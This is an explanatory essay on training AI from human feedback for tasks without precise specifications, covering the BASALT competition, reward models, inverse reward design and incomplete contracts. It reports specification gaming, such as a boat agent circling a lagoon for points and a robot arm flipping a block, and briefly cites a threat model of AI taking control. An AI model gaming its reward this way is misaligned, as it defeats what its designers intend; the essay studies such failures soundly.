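# Learning from human feedback when a task cannot be precisely specified, and what this has to do with regulation and value alignment

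## The argument and the background it needs

Methods for learning from human feedback train AI systems on evidence people give about what they want. A person can show the system how to do a task, pick the better of two attempts, or point out where an attempt went wrong. Much of machine learning relies instead on a target that a computer can calculate unaided, such as the score in a game or the correct label for a photograph. The best-known method that uses human feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it to problems that are hard to specify and credits the release of ChatGPT with making it famous.

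In the video game Minecraft, players roam a landscape of cubes where they can dig, build and pour water. One task that is hard to specify is to "create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it". Anyone who knows the game can start right away and can judge other people's attempts, but writing a computer program to judge them takes more thought.

Parts of the marking are easy to automate. A program with access to the game's data could check that the player emptied a bucket, that the water now runs over an edge and drops at least, say, five blocks, and that the waterfall is in the picture. The adjectives are harder to check. Competitors in 2021 had to make a "beautiful" waterfall and photograph it from "a good angle", according to AIcrowd's *MakeWaterfall*, the page that described the task. Later documentation from MineRL, the project behind the software, uses the phrase "a nice view". A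 programmer could write rules for those words too, perhaps giving more points for a taller fall or for a picture in which water fills a third of the frame. But a close-up of bare rock with a strip of water down one side would pass the second test, and nobody would call it scenic.

The competition's rules made even the easy parts harder. Competitors could not read the game's internal data, such as the distance to the nearest tree or the type of each surrounding block, because, as AIcrowd explains, the real world has no such data. A competitor who wanted to score waterfalls in code had to start from the image on the screen, so even checking whether water ran over an edge required image recognition.

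### Agents, policies and rewards

The argument takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The *agent* makes the decisions, and the *environment* is everything it acts on. At each step the agent observes the *state* of the environment and takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on states. A *reward function* takes a state and an action and returns a number that represents how well the agent is doing. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent", and much of the dispute is about giving a formula such a strong role.

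*Training* is the search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity to maximise as

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $s_0$ the starting state, and $R(s_t, a_t)$ the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The sum adds up the rewards from the first step to the last, and the $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything that chance might do along the way.

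Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that learns from scratch to control a room's temperature. The state is the temperature, and the only actions are to turn the heater on or off. The reward at each step is 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings. If the room is within the target range for four steps out of ten, the total reward is 4; a policy that turns the heater on when the room is cold might get 9. Training favours whatever raises the total, and after many rounds the thermostat controls the temperature well. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training makes many small changes to the network's internal numbers, each of which makes well-rewarded actions a little more likely.

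The same terms fit the waterfall agent and a chatbot:

| | Thermostat | Waterfall agent | Chatbot trained with RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Room temperature | The view on the screen | The user's prompt |
| Action | Heater on or off | Key presses and mouse movements | The whole reply |
| Reward | 1 near the target temperature, otherwise 0 | None supplied | A score from a reward model |

A *reward model* is a second AI system that learns from human judgements to predict how people would rate a result. Its predictions then serve as the reward. Somebody wrote the thermostat's reward in a single line that captures more or less everything people want from a thermostat, but nobody has such a line for the other two columns.

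In reinforcement learning, "value" means expected future reward, the $V$ in the formula above, while in "value alignment" it means a moral or ethical principle. Lambert notes that both senses appear in the RLHF literature, sometimes without any indication of which one the writer means.

### The BASALT proposal

Shah, Wild and colleagues set out the argument in July 2021 in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*. They proposed a contest called MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Seven of the thirteen authors belonged to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, according to CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021). The others came from places including OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon University.

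Competitors had to train agents for four tasks: making the waterfall, finding a cave, building an animal pen and filling it, and building a village house in the style of its neighbours. The organisers supplied a one-paragraph English description of each task and some recordings of people doing it, but no reward function. Human raters scored the agents by watching videos of two agents doing the same task and picking the one that did better.

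The choice of tasks made human raters necessary, because success at a task with no reward function has to be measured by human judgement. Shah, who led the project, explained in the Alignment Newsletter that any automatic evaluation of the agents would also have given competitors a reward function to train on. The organisers did let competitors try to write their own reward functions, but bet that this would not get anyone very far.

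Shah and colleagues claim three benefits for learning from human feedback. AI could take on more tasks, including those without a formal specification. Governments could regulate AI more effectively, because a law could require developers to train for a property such as fairness as a reasonable person understands it, without defining it mathematically. And the research would make progress on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue human objectives. The announcement of the 2022 NeurIPS contest, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback*, repeats all three claims, with "AI alignment" in place of "value alignment".

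### The argument in seven steps

The proposal spreads its case over several pages and does not number it. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. Many tasks that people want done have no crisp specification, meaning no statement of the task from which a fixed procedure could check success without further judgement.
2. A system that optimises a written reward function for such a task will depart from what its designers intend.
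3. People can still give evidence of what they want.
4. AI systems can learn from that evidence well enough to do the task.
5. Developers should therefore train systems on human feedback for such tasks.
6. Doing so makes AI easier to regulate.
7. Doing so is also progress on value alignment.

The first four steps are claims about tasks, people and machines, and evidence can count for or against each of them. Step 5 is supposed to follow from them, but strictly it does not. Even if written rewards fail and human feedback works, another method might work better or cost less, so the "should" in step 5 needs a comparison with the alternatives. The proposal is more modest on this point than the list of steps. According to its abstract, "multiple solutions have been proposed" for tasks without a crisp specification, and the competition concentrates on one of them, human feedback.

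Steps 6 and 7 depend more on step 4 than on step 5. If systems cannot learn what people mean by "fair" from the evidence people give, a law requiring developers to train for fairness in this way achieves little, and there is less reason to hope for value alignment. If systems can learn it but a rival method is cheaper for most commercial work, step 5 becomes doubtful as general advice, but a regulator might still have good use for human feedback.

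The phrase "well enough" in step 4 has no fixed standard. For a Minecraft waterfall, an agent that usually produces something pretty would be good enough. Shah and colleagues also have in mind recommender systems that promote what is good for their users, where a small but systematic error would affect a great many people.

### What counts as feedback

Shah and colleagues use "feedback" to mean any information about the designer's intent, which is broader than the ordinary sense of a reaction to something already done. The AIcrowd page describes several forms it could take in the competition. Demonstrations are recordings of people doing the task, and the organisers supplied 40 to 80 of these for each one. In a comparison, a person watches two of the agent's own attempts and says which is better. In a correction, a person tells the agent what it should have done, for example that it should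 have made a waterfall when it stood in a good spot and did nothing. The page suggests demonstrations for getting started, comparisons for general improvement and corrections for particular faults, and says a mixture might work better than any one of them.

A written reward function also counts as feedback under this definition, because the designer uses it to say what they want. The argument is therefore only against treating a reward function as the definitive statement of how the agent should behave in every possible situation, when it is one more piece of evidence and may be faulty.

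This breadth makes step 3 easy to grant, since it is hard to imagine someone who wants a thing done but can give no information about it. It also makes step 5 a more modest claim than it sounds, because a programmer who writes a reward function, watches the agent go wrong and writes a better one is already giving feedback in the proposal's sense. RLHF is much narrower. In the standard recipe, people compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the original model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Findings about RLHF are therefore about one way of learning from feedback and may not apply to the others.

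### A prediction and a piece of advice

Step 5 can be read as a prediction that developers who want AI to do tasks nobody can specify will be driven to use human feedback, whether or not they care about safety or regulation. It can also be read as advice about what developers ought to do.

There is now a fair amount of history to check the prediction against. According to the NeurIPS announcement, researchers "have turned towards" fine-tuning from human feedback (further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of data) because so many useful tasks are hard to specify in code. Lambert gives RLHF much of the credit for the success of ChatGPT, but describes it as "just one piece" of how developers now refine language models. They also use verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and these have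 become one of the main areas of innovation. That fits the prediction as long as the prediction covers only tasks that cannot be precisely specified. Lambert's example of such a task is writing a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. He prints two, from different chatbots, and no fact settles which is better, as one would settle who is president of the United States. If developers found a way to train for good poems without asking anyone to judge them, that would count against the prediction.

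Shah's reasoning for the advice is that current AI systems treat the objectives they receive as certain, although those objectives are usually wrong in some way. This can lead the systems to pursue harmful subgoals, so it might be better to build systems that keep learning the objective from people.

Someone can accept the prediction and still think the practice is dangerous. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra describes training on human feedback and other measures of performance, across a wide variety of tasks, as the most straightforward route to extremely powerful AI, requiring very little new technique. Cotra argues that if companies race down that route with only basic and obvious precautions, AI systems will likely take control from humans. (The race and the limited precautions are simplifying assumptions, not forecasts.) If Cotra is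 right, the popularity of human feedback is no reason to think it safe. Wide adoption supports the prediction, but the advice needs evidence that systems trained this way do what people want, and do it better than they would under some other method.

Sceptics can object to every step. Against step 1, they reply that many tasks which look impossible to specify can be broken down into written criteria that a person or a program can check one at a time. Step 2 may be too pessimistic about designers, who can watch what an agent does and keep repairing its reward function until the result is close enough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) challenges steps 3 and 4. It argues that human judgement is systematically flawed on some tasks, and that people's approval of work on those tasks does not show that the work is correct. Against step 5, sceptics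 object that written criteria and automatic checks could do the job with far less human labour. Against step 6, they object that reasonable people disagree about what is fair or good for a user, which Shah and colleagues concede in a footnote, so a regulator would still have to decide whose understanding counts. Against step 7, they point out that a designer may intend something that is bad for everybody else, and a system that learns this intent perfectly is no better aligned with human values.

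## What it means for a task to lack a crisp specification

The argument starts from the claim that many tasks have no crisp specification. The 2021 proposal uses "crisp" and "fuzzy" without defining them. The alignment researcher Jan Leike used the pair as the title of a November 2024 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and Bowkis and colleagues follow him in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. At the crisp end, someone can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as when a mathematician proves a result. At the fuzzy end, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues' examples of fuzzy tasks include working out what a research paper implies and identifying the objects in a picture.

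The picture example shows that a task can lack a specification even when everyone would give the same verdict on every result, so the two parts of the fuzzy definition don't always occur together. People rarely disagree about whether a photograph contains a bus, but nobody can write down, in terms of the colour of each dot, what makes it a photograph of a bus. Step 1 requires only a missing specification, though disagreement often accompanies it and makes matters worse.

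*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) offers a practical test of whether a task is well specified, based on experience with Terminal Bench, a collection of test tasks for AI agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Two experts read the task description, and each writes a program to check results. If the task is well specified, any result that passes one program also passes the other. Two chess players would write equivalent programs to recognise checkmate. If two Minecraft players wrote checks for "waterfall", one might require a drop of at least three blocks and the other at least five, so a four-block fall would pass only the first check. They would hardly know how to begin writing a check for "scenic".

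A crisp check, one that runs as a fixed procedure without further judgement, can still specify a slightly different task from the one somebody asked for. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) gives an example from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The instruction for one task is to stack a bowl on the front bowl, but the program that marks the attempt requires the back one. The paper also reports a manual review of every task in another set, RoboDojo. In 20 of those tasks, some attempts pass the check without following the instruction, or the reverse, most commonly because the check includes a rule that the instruction leaves out, or a hard numerical cut-off.

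It is hard to find out how many tasks are fuzzy, because the obvious place to look is benchmarks, and the people who build them leave fuzzy tasks out. Bercovich tells contributors to reject any task with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". That is sensible advice for a benchmark, but *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that excluding these tasks biases the sample. The post suggests that long software projects contain more fuzzy work than the tests do, so test scores may overstate what models can do. This is a practitioner's impression, not a count. Step 1 is surely right that many tasks are fuzzy, but nobody has measured how many.

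### Four separate difficulties

A task is hard to *specify* if nobody can state it in a way that lets a fixed procedure check success. It is hard to *demonstrate* if people cannot do it for a system to copy, and hard to *judge* if they cannot reliably tell a good result from a bad one. It is *burdensome* to judge if doing so well takes a lot of time or money, or puts someone in danger. These difficulties occur in different combinations, though people often call a task "fuzzy" or "hard to verify" without distinguishing them. The classifications below are rough, and the judge is an ordinary adult unless the task plainly calls for a specialist.

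| Task | Hard to specify? | Hard to demonstrate? | Hard to judge? | Costly to judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at chess | No | Yes, against a strong opponent | No | No |
| Proving a theorem | No, once the statement is in a formal language | Often very | No, with a proof checker | Little by machine, a lot for a human referee |
| Spotting a bus in a picture | Yes | No | No | No |
| Writing a good summary | Yes | No | Only if the judge doesn't know the article | Yes, if the article is long |
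| A simulated robot's backflip | Partly | Yes | No | A few seconds per comparison |
| A scenic waterfall | Yes | No | Not very, though tastes differ | The time it takes to watch a video |
| Judging whether a research result bears on safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in expert time and sometimes in danger |

The argument does not apply to chess and theorem-proving, which have crisp specifications. Few people can beat a grandmaster or prove a new theorem, but a machine can check whether someone has, so a developer can train a model on the result without asking anyone's opinion.

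The argument for learning from human feedback is strongest when a task is hard to specify but easy to judge, as with the bus, the waterfall and most summaries. A written reward is likely to go wrong in these cases, while people's judgments are good evidence of what they want. Those judgments are even more valuable if the task is also hard to demonstrate, because the system has nobody to imitate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses such cases by training systems on behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily perform. In its best-known example, Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg and a body unlike a human's, learned to do backflips in less than an hour from 900 comparisons between pairs of short clips.

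The backflip is a weaker example of a missing specification than it first appears. The paper says it is unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function for such behaviour. Yet OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a blog post about the same work, reports that the researchers wrote one in two hours and that it worked, although the resulting backflip was "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons. So "do a backflip" can be specified well enough in code, and elegance was the hard part, much as "beautiful" was for the waterfall. The researchers who found the trained robot more elegant had also supplied its feedback, so it was likely to suit their taste. Human feedback still took about half as long and gave a result they preferred, which is a good reason to use it, but a different reason from the one in step 1.

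Judging whether a task was done well is often easier than doing it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike points out that working out which smartphone you would prefer to buy is much easier than building one. Leike mentions signatures as an exception, because signing your name takes a second, but telling whether a given scribble is your signature can be difficult. For a task like that, demonstrations would be better evidence than judgments.

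The argument is weakest in the last row of the table. Bowkis and colleagues define a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task as one without clear evaluation criteria on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If judges make random mistakes, a developer can ask more judges and average their answers. But if they all err in the same direction, averaging preserves the error, and training on their approval favours answers that look right to them. The paper's historical example is the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves travelled through. They widely accepted it without good evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it.

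One question that seems to lack a crisp specification is how much we can learn from an experiment on one AI system about whether a different, more capable system is safe. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes three kinds of research by how their results can be evaluated. In the first, the main question is whether some number went up. The second, "normal science", has experiments and testable predictions, and it includes mathematics because the methods of evaluation there are so strong. In the third, conceptual research, people can't rely mainly on experiments or formal proof. Safety research includes all three, but the judgement about what a result means for safety is often conceptual.

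Good writing, by contrast, is fuzzy but easy to supervise, according to Bowkis and colleagues, since people can give a reliable training signal. They think models' skill at writing more likely comes from training on writing, or on tasks much like it, with human feedback or the models' own criticism, than from training on checkable problems such as mathematics. Some people take that skill as a sign that training on checkable problems will carry over to every kind of fuzzy task, but if Bowkis and colleagues are right, it is weak evidence of how the same models would do on tasks that people are bad at judging.

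How hard a task is to judge also depends on the judge. A doctor can assess a summary of a medical trial that would fool most readers. Bowkis and colleagues propose using such tasks in experiments where non-experts are the judges who need help and the expert's verdict is treated as the correct answer. For many fuzzy tasks, it is therefore enough to hire better judges. That would not have helped with the aether, because the experts themselves were wrong.

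A check can be simple and still expensive, so cost is a separate problem from error. For this reason, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which is about software engineering, specifies tasks that are "easy-and-cheap-to-verify". When the expense is labour, engineering can reduce it. Reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of an agent's experience, which is too much for a person to watch and score. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a reward model on people's comparisons, so that people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took roughly five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

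It is harder to engineer around feedback that comes late or is dangerous to get. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of writing a good document on company culture. It is hard to judge the document right away, though its quality may eventually show up in profits. The most direct test of a new drug is to give it to patients, but that could kill them. Tests in a petri dish are safe but may not predict what happens in a body. The note raises the concern that some questions about advanced AI have no good equivalent of the petri dish, because the direct way to find out whether a very powerful system is safe is to deploy it. People might then recognise a bad result, but too late to use their verdict for training.

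### Why a specification may be missing

Some instructions have exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Shah and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to buy her a diamond necklace without realising that she will then be unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would probably point this out before buying anything, and might refuse. A programmer could add a rule about rent, but next month the problem might be a tax bill, and a rule to ask before every large purchase would exasperate a jewellery dealer. Shah and colleagues propose training the assistant to check with its user whenever a person in its place would.

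In other cases people follow something like a rule that they cannot put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of recognising a friend's face among thousands, which you can do even though you probably can't explain how. He also noticed that the police had partly solved this problem. A witness who cannot describe a suspect can still pick out the right nose and mouth from a large collection of pictures, and the police can assemble a likeness from them, although the witness still cannot explain how the matching works. A person comparing two clips of a robot uses the same ability, because they can recognise a graceful backflip without defining one. Human feedback seems best suited to this kind of missing specification.

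Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a more radical worry about whether any rule can settle how people should apply it. In one example, a teacher asks a pupil to write a series by adding two each time. The pupil is correct up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, and insists that this is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule with a second rule, but the pupil may misapply that one too. At some point explanations run out, and people may still go on differently.

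If this is a problem for "build a house in the style of the village", it is equally a problem for addition, so it cannot by itself explain why one is fuzzy and the other crisp. The difference is how much people agree when they apply the words. They agree so completely about addition that engineers can build the practice into a machine, but they agree much less about architectural style. Bercovich's test with the two experts is, in effect, a way to measure this agreement. Even the crispest tasks depend on some shared understanding. Bercovich recalls, for example, an AI model that judged a benchmark task's instructions insufficient because one of the tests assumed that a person was less than three metres tall.

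Disagreement can also mean that no specification exists until somebody makes a decision. Suppose two people rate videos for a recommender system meant to be good for its users. One thinks an hour of football clips cheers a user up, and the other thinks it keeps the user from getting enough sleep. If they disagree about what matters in life, and not just about the facts, more ratings will not produce a specification. A system can learn to match either rater or some average of the two, but somebody has to choose which. A law that uses words like "fair" has the same problem.

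People change their minds about what they want when they see what they get. Someone who asks for a house in the village style may realise that the neighbours' view matters only after the agent has built a tower in front of it. Shah and colleagues consider this an advantage of human feedback, because people can give different feedback once they understand the task better. But written checks can also be revised. Bercovich describes benchmark authors who watch agents attempt a task and find correct solutions that their own program would reject, so that writing the program becomes "a discovery process". The advantage therefore belongs to whichever method is easier to revise, since a reward model, like a written check, reflects old aims until someone updates it.

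### Whether a trained classifier supplies the missing specification

In a strip of the web comic *xkcd*, a programmer can easily check whether a user took a photograph in a national park, but would need "a research team and five years" to check whether it is of a bird. Willison (2024) points out in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today* that image classifiers have since made the bird check trivial. These programs learn from examples to sort pictures into categories, and they can check for a bus just as easily.

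This is a difficulty for step 1. A trained classifier is a fixed procedure that always gives the same answer for the same picture, without anyone having to exercise further judgement. If a crisp specification requires only that, then "contains a bus" has gained one within a couple of decades, even though buses have changed little. Calling a task fuzzy would then describe the tools people have rather than the task itself.

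This is partly true even for difficult work. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 language models, spanning three years of development, to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest models got nowhere near a correct result, so an automatic check would have had nothing to mark. Anyone who had tried the task only on those models might have concluded that it was unverifiable, when the problem was that the models were not capable enough.

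People can have a way to verify results without having a specification for the task. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy describes older software as good at automating what people can specify, and newer, trained software as good at automating what people can verify. The bus classifier is the newer kind. Nobody worked out what makes a picture a picture of a bus. Instead, the developers collected many photographs with labels that people had agreed to, and trained a network until its answers matched the labels. Verification still depends on human judgements, but the developers gathered them beforehand. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a simpler example of work done in advance. Checking an answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial with the answer key, but somebody had to solve the problem to write the key.

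One way to tell a specification from a proxy is to see how people settle a disagreement with it. If a chess program reports checkmate and a player insists that the king can escape, they can check the rules of chess. If a classifier labels a picture of a loaf of bread as a bus, there are no such rules to check, so people look at the picture, see bread, and conclude that the classifier is wrong. The classifier's output is therefore a proxy for what people mean by "bus". It may be an excellent proxy for sorting holiday photographs, but if a developer used it to reward an agent for drawing buses, the agent might draw something that the classifier labels as a bus but no person would.

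A reward model is a similar stand-in, trained on ratings instead of labels, and so is a language model that grades work against written criteria. The proposal uses "feedback" broadly enough to include the labels on the photographs, since they are information about what the designer wants. (Its abstract contrasts human feedback only with labelled data whose categories were fixed beforehand.) The classifier therefore makes a fuzzy task checkable in much the same way that the argument recommends, so it would be a strange counterexample to the claim that developers should learn such tasks from people.

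The objection does refute a stronger claim, that a person must check every result of a fuzzy task. A trained model can do nearly all of the checking when people agree in their judgments but can't explain them, as with buses and faces. If people disagree, however, training only hides the choice of whose judgment to follow. For example, a classifier trained on thousands of ratings of Minecraft waterfalls would give a definite answer for every picture. But if half the available raters like mist and half want a clear sky, its answers will depend on which raters the developer hired.

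## Why written reward functions miss what designers intend

A designer who cannot specify a task exactly can still write a rough reward function. Step 2 of the argument is that a system that optimises such a reward will depart too far from what the designer intends.

Managers had this problem long before AI developers did. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Managers at a large American insurance company wanted staff to pay claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but often kept quiet when they were overpaid, so new staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The managers also hoped pay rises would encourage good work, but the rises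 mainly encouraged good attendance. An outstanding worker got 5% and nearly everyone else got 4%, but anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise.

Kerr puts part of the blame on a fascination with "objective" criteria. Simple, quantifiable standards may work where a job is highly predictable, but elsewhere people pursue the standard at the expense of its purpose. It is easier to count a professor's publications than to judge their teaching, so universities mostly reward publications. What the reward leaves out tends to be hard to specify, which is why the article is relevant to step 2.

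Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that it can be wise to reward one while hoping for the other. This presumably depends on employees who care about the second goal without extra pay, and Kerr agrees that some do. But an agent that learns only from its reward has no separate reason to pursue the second goal.

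The best-known example in AI comes from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people assume the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

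In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples by then. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of lifting one block onto the other, which is fairly hard, the arm turned the red block upside down so that its bottom face was on top.

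### Treating the reward as evidence

Shah and colleagues attribute the boat's behaviour to treating a written reward as definitive when it is only evidence of what the designer wants. The score in CoastRunners was reasonable evidence that the researchers wanted a boat that races well, but very poor evidence that they wanted one that circles in a lagoon while on fire. The training optimised the score without accounting for this difference.

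Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this diagnosis into a calculation. They start from how people write rewards. A designer pictures some particular setting, such as a park with lawns and dirt paths, and chooses a reward that makes the robot behave well there. The method's one central assumption is that designers are more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in that setting is good by their true standards. The robot can then reason backwards from the reward it received to what the designer probably wants, using Bayes' rule:

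$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\; P(w)$$

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability that a candidate reward is the true one, given the reward that the designer wrote. The symbols are as follows:

- $w^*$ is the true reward, in the form of a list of weights with one number for each feature that matters, such as a square of grass. $w$ is a candidate for it.
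- $\tilde{w}$ is the list of weights the designer wrote, and $\tilde{M}$ is the setting they had in mind (the training world).
- $\tilde{\phi}$ counts the features the robot meets, on average, when it optimises the written reward in the training world. It might be six squares of dirt and none of grass.
- $w^\top \tilde{\phi}$ multiplies each count by its weight in $w$ and adds up the results. It measures how good the robot's behaviour in the training world is if $w$ is what the designer really wants.
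- $\beta$ represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. At zero, the designer might as well choose at random.
- $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so that the written reward is compared with the alternatives.
- $P(w)$ is the *prior*, the probability of $w$ before the robot sees the written reward, and $\propto$ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1.

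### A robot meets lava

The paper's example is a robot that has to cross varied terrain to reach a target. Suppose the designer gives it 10 points for reaching the target, subtracts 1 for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass, and includes no term for lava because the training world has no lava. In that world, the robot can cross six squares of dirt or take a shortcut over four squares of grass. The dirt route scores 10 − 6 = 4 and the grass route scores 10 − 12 = −2, so the robot takes the dirt route.

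The designer might want any of three things, each with a prior probability of one third. In the first case, lava is harmless and the written reward is correct. In the second, lava is disastrous and each square should carry a penalty of 100 points. In the third, lava is harmless and the designer doesn't mind grass, so a square of grass should carry a penalty of only 1 point, the same as dirt.

For simplicity, suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the designer could have written only one other reward, which would have sent the robot over the grass. If lava is harmless, the fraction in the formula is $e^4/(e^4 + e^{-2})$, or about 0.998. If lava is ruinous, the fraction is the same, because neither route in the training world touches lava and so the 100-point penalty never applies. If the designer doesn't mind grass, the short cut is worth 10 − 4 = 6, so the fraction is $e^4/(e^4 + e^6)$, or about 0.12.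 Scaling the three fractions to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 47%, 47% and 6%.

The written reward is therefore good evidence that the designer dislikes grass, but it gives no evidence about whether lava is harmless or ruinous. Those two possibilities were equally likely at the start and still are.

The robot then works in a place that does have lava. It can go straight to the target over four squares of dirt and two of lava, or go around the lava over nine squares of dirt.

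| Route | Value if lava is harmless | Value if lava is ruinous | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 6 | −194 | −194 |
| Round the lava | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A robot that optimises the written reward literally compares 6 with 1 and drives into the lava. A cautious planner looks at the worst case for each route, compares −194 with 1, and goes round. (The third candidate makes no difference here because neither route crosses grass.)

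The planner's caution matters as much as the calculation of probabilities. Suppose the robot also assigns an equal probability to lava being treasure, worth 100 points a square. The three possible values of lava now average zero, and a robot that maximised the average reward would drive into it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average reward amounts to planning with a single reward function, which discards the uncertainty the robot has calculated. But they admit that a cautious robot also avoids pleasant surprises, including "a giant pot of gold". They expect that the robot will eventually have to ask the designer.

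In simulations, robots that used this method ended up in lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings that differed by terrain. It did worse when the robot first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the robot could easily mistake lava for the target.

The method does more to explain why written rewards fail than to make them work on tasks that are hard to specify. It works only if at least one candidate reward is close to the true one, and the candidates here are weighted sums of features that somebody has chosen. Nobody has a list of features whose weighted sum measures how scenic something is. The experiments also assume that designers make random errors, though real designers may all overlook the same thing.

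### Why people manage with incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. A contract that specified what should happen in every possible situation would be impossibly long, so real contracts leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side meant that the seller must deliver after a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the seemingly complete promise omits both exceptions.

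They then compare a worker and a robot who both earn a reward for each box they carry across a room. When a vase stands in the way, the worker walks round the vase even though their contract has no term about vases. A court could make the worker pay for the damage, the employer might fire them, other people would think badly of them and they would probably feel ashamed. Courts and customs in effect add an unwritten term to the contract. Nothing adds such a term to a reward function that counts boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over if that is the quickest way.

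Reward functions are incomplete for some of the same reasons that contracts are. Designers can't think of every case, and covering the ones they do think of takes time and money. They may not know how to express some of what they want in code. They may also leave gaps on purpose, planning to revise the reward once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for it as economists plan for incomplete contracts.

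A result from economics suggests that adding terms to a reward may not fix it. If schools pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can be better. Likewise, rewarding a self-driving car for arriving quickly is easier than rewarding it for letting other drivers in. A strong reward for speed could therefore make the car's driving worse overall, even if it measured speed perfectly.

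The comparison between the worker and the robot is out of date in one respect. In 2018 a robot had no way to look up what people think about broken vases, whereas a modern language model has read a great deal about law and manners and could tell you to go around the vase. But a worker also faces consequences for ignoring customs. If training gives a model full reward for moving the boxes whether or not the vase breaks, the model's knowledge that people like vases doesn't change its reward.

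### What careful designers can achieve

A sceptic could blame these failures on carelessness. Clark and Amodei used the CoastRunners score unchanged, and a large bonus for finishing might have solved their problem. Krakovna and colleagues say the Lego reward should also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can watch what an agent does, add what they forgot and try again. Clark and Amodei themselves acknowledge in their OpenAI post about the boat that imperfect proxies often work well.

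Written rewards have also produced some of the most famous successes in AI, including those Shah and colleagues mention in the board game Go and the video games Dota and StarCraft. Like the boat in the lagoon, AlphaGo did something its designers had not foreseen when it played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues use the move to show that an agent's ingenuity is welcome when the specification is right.

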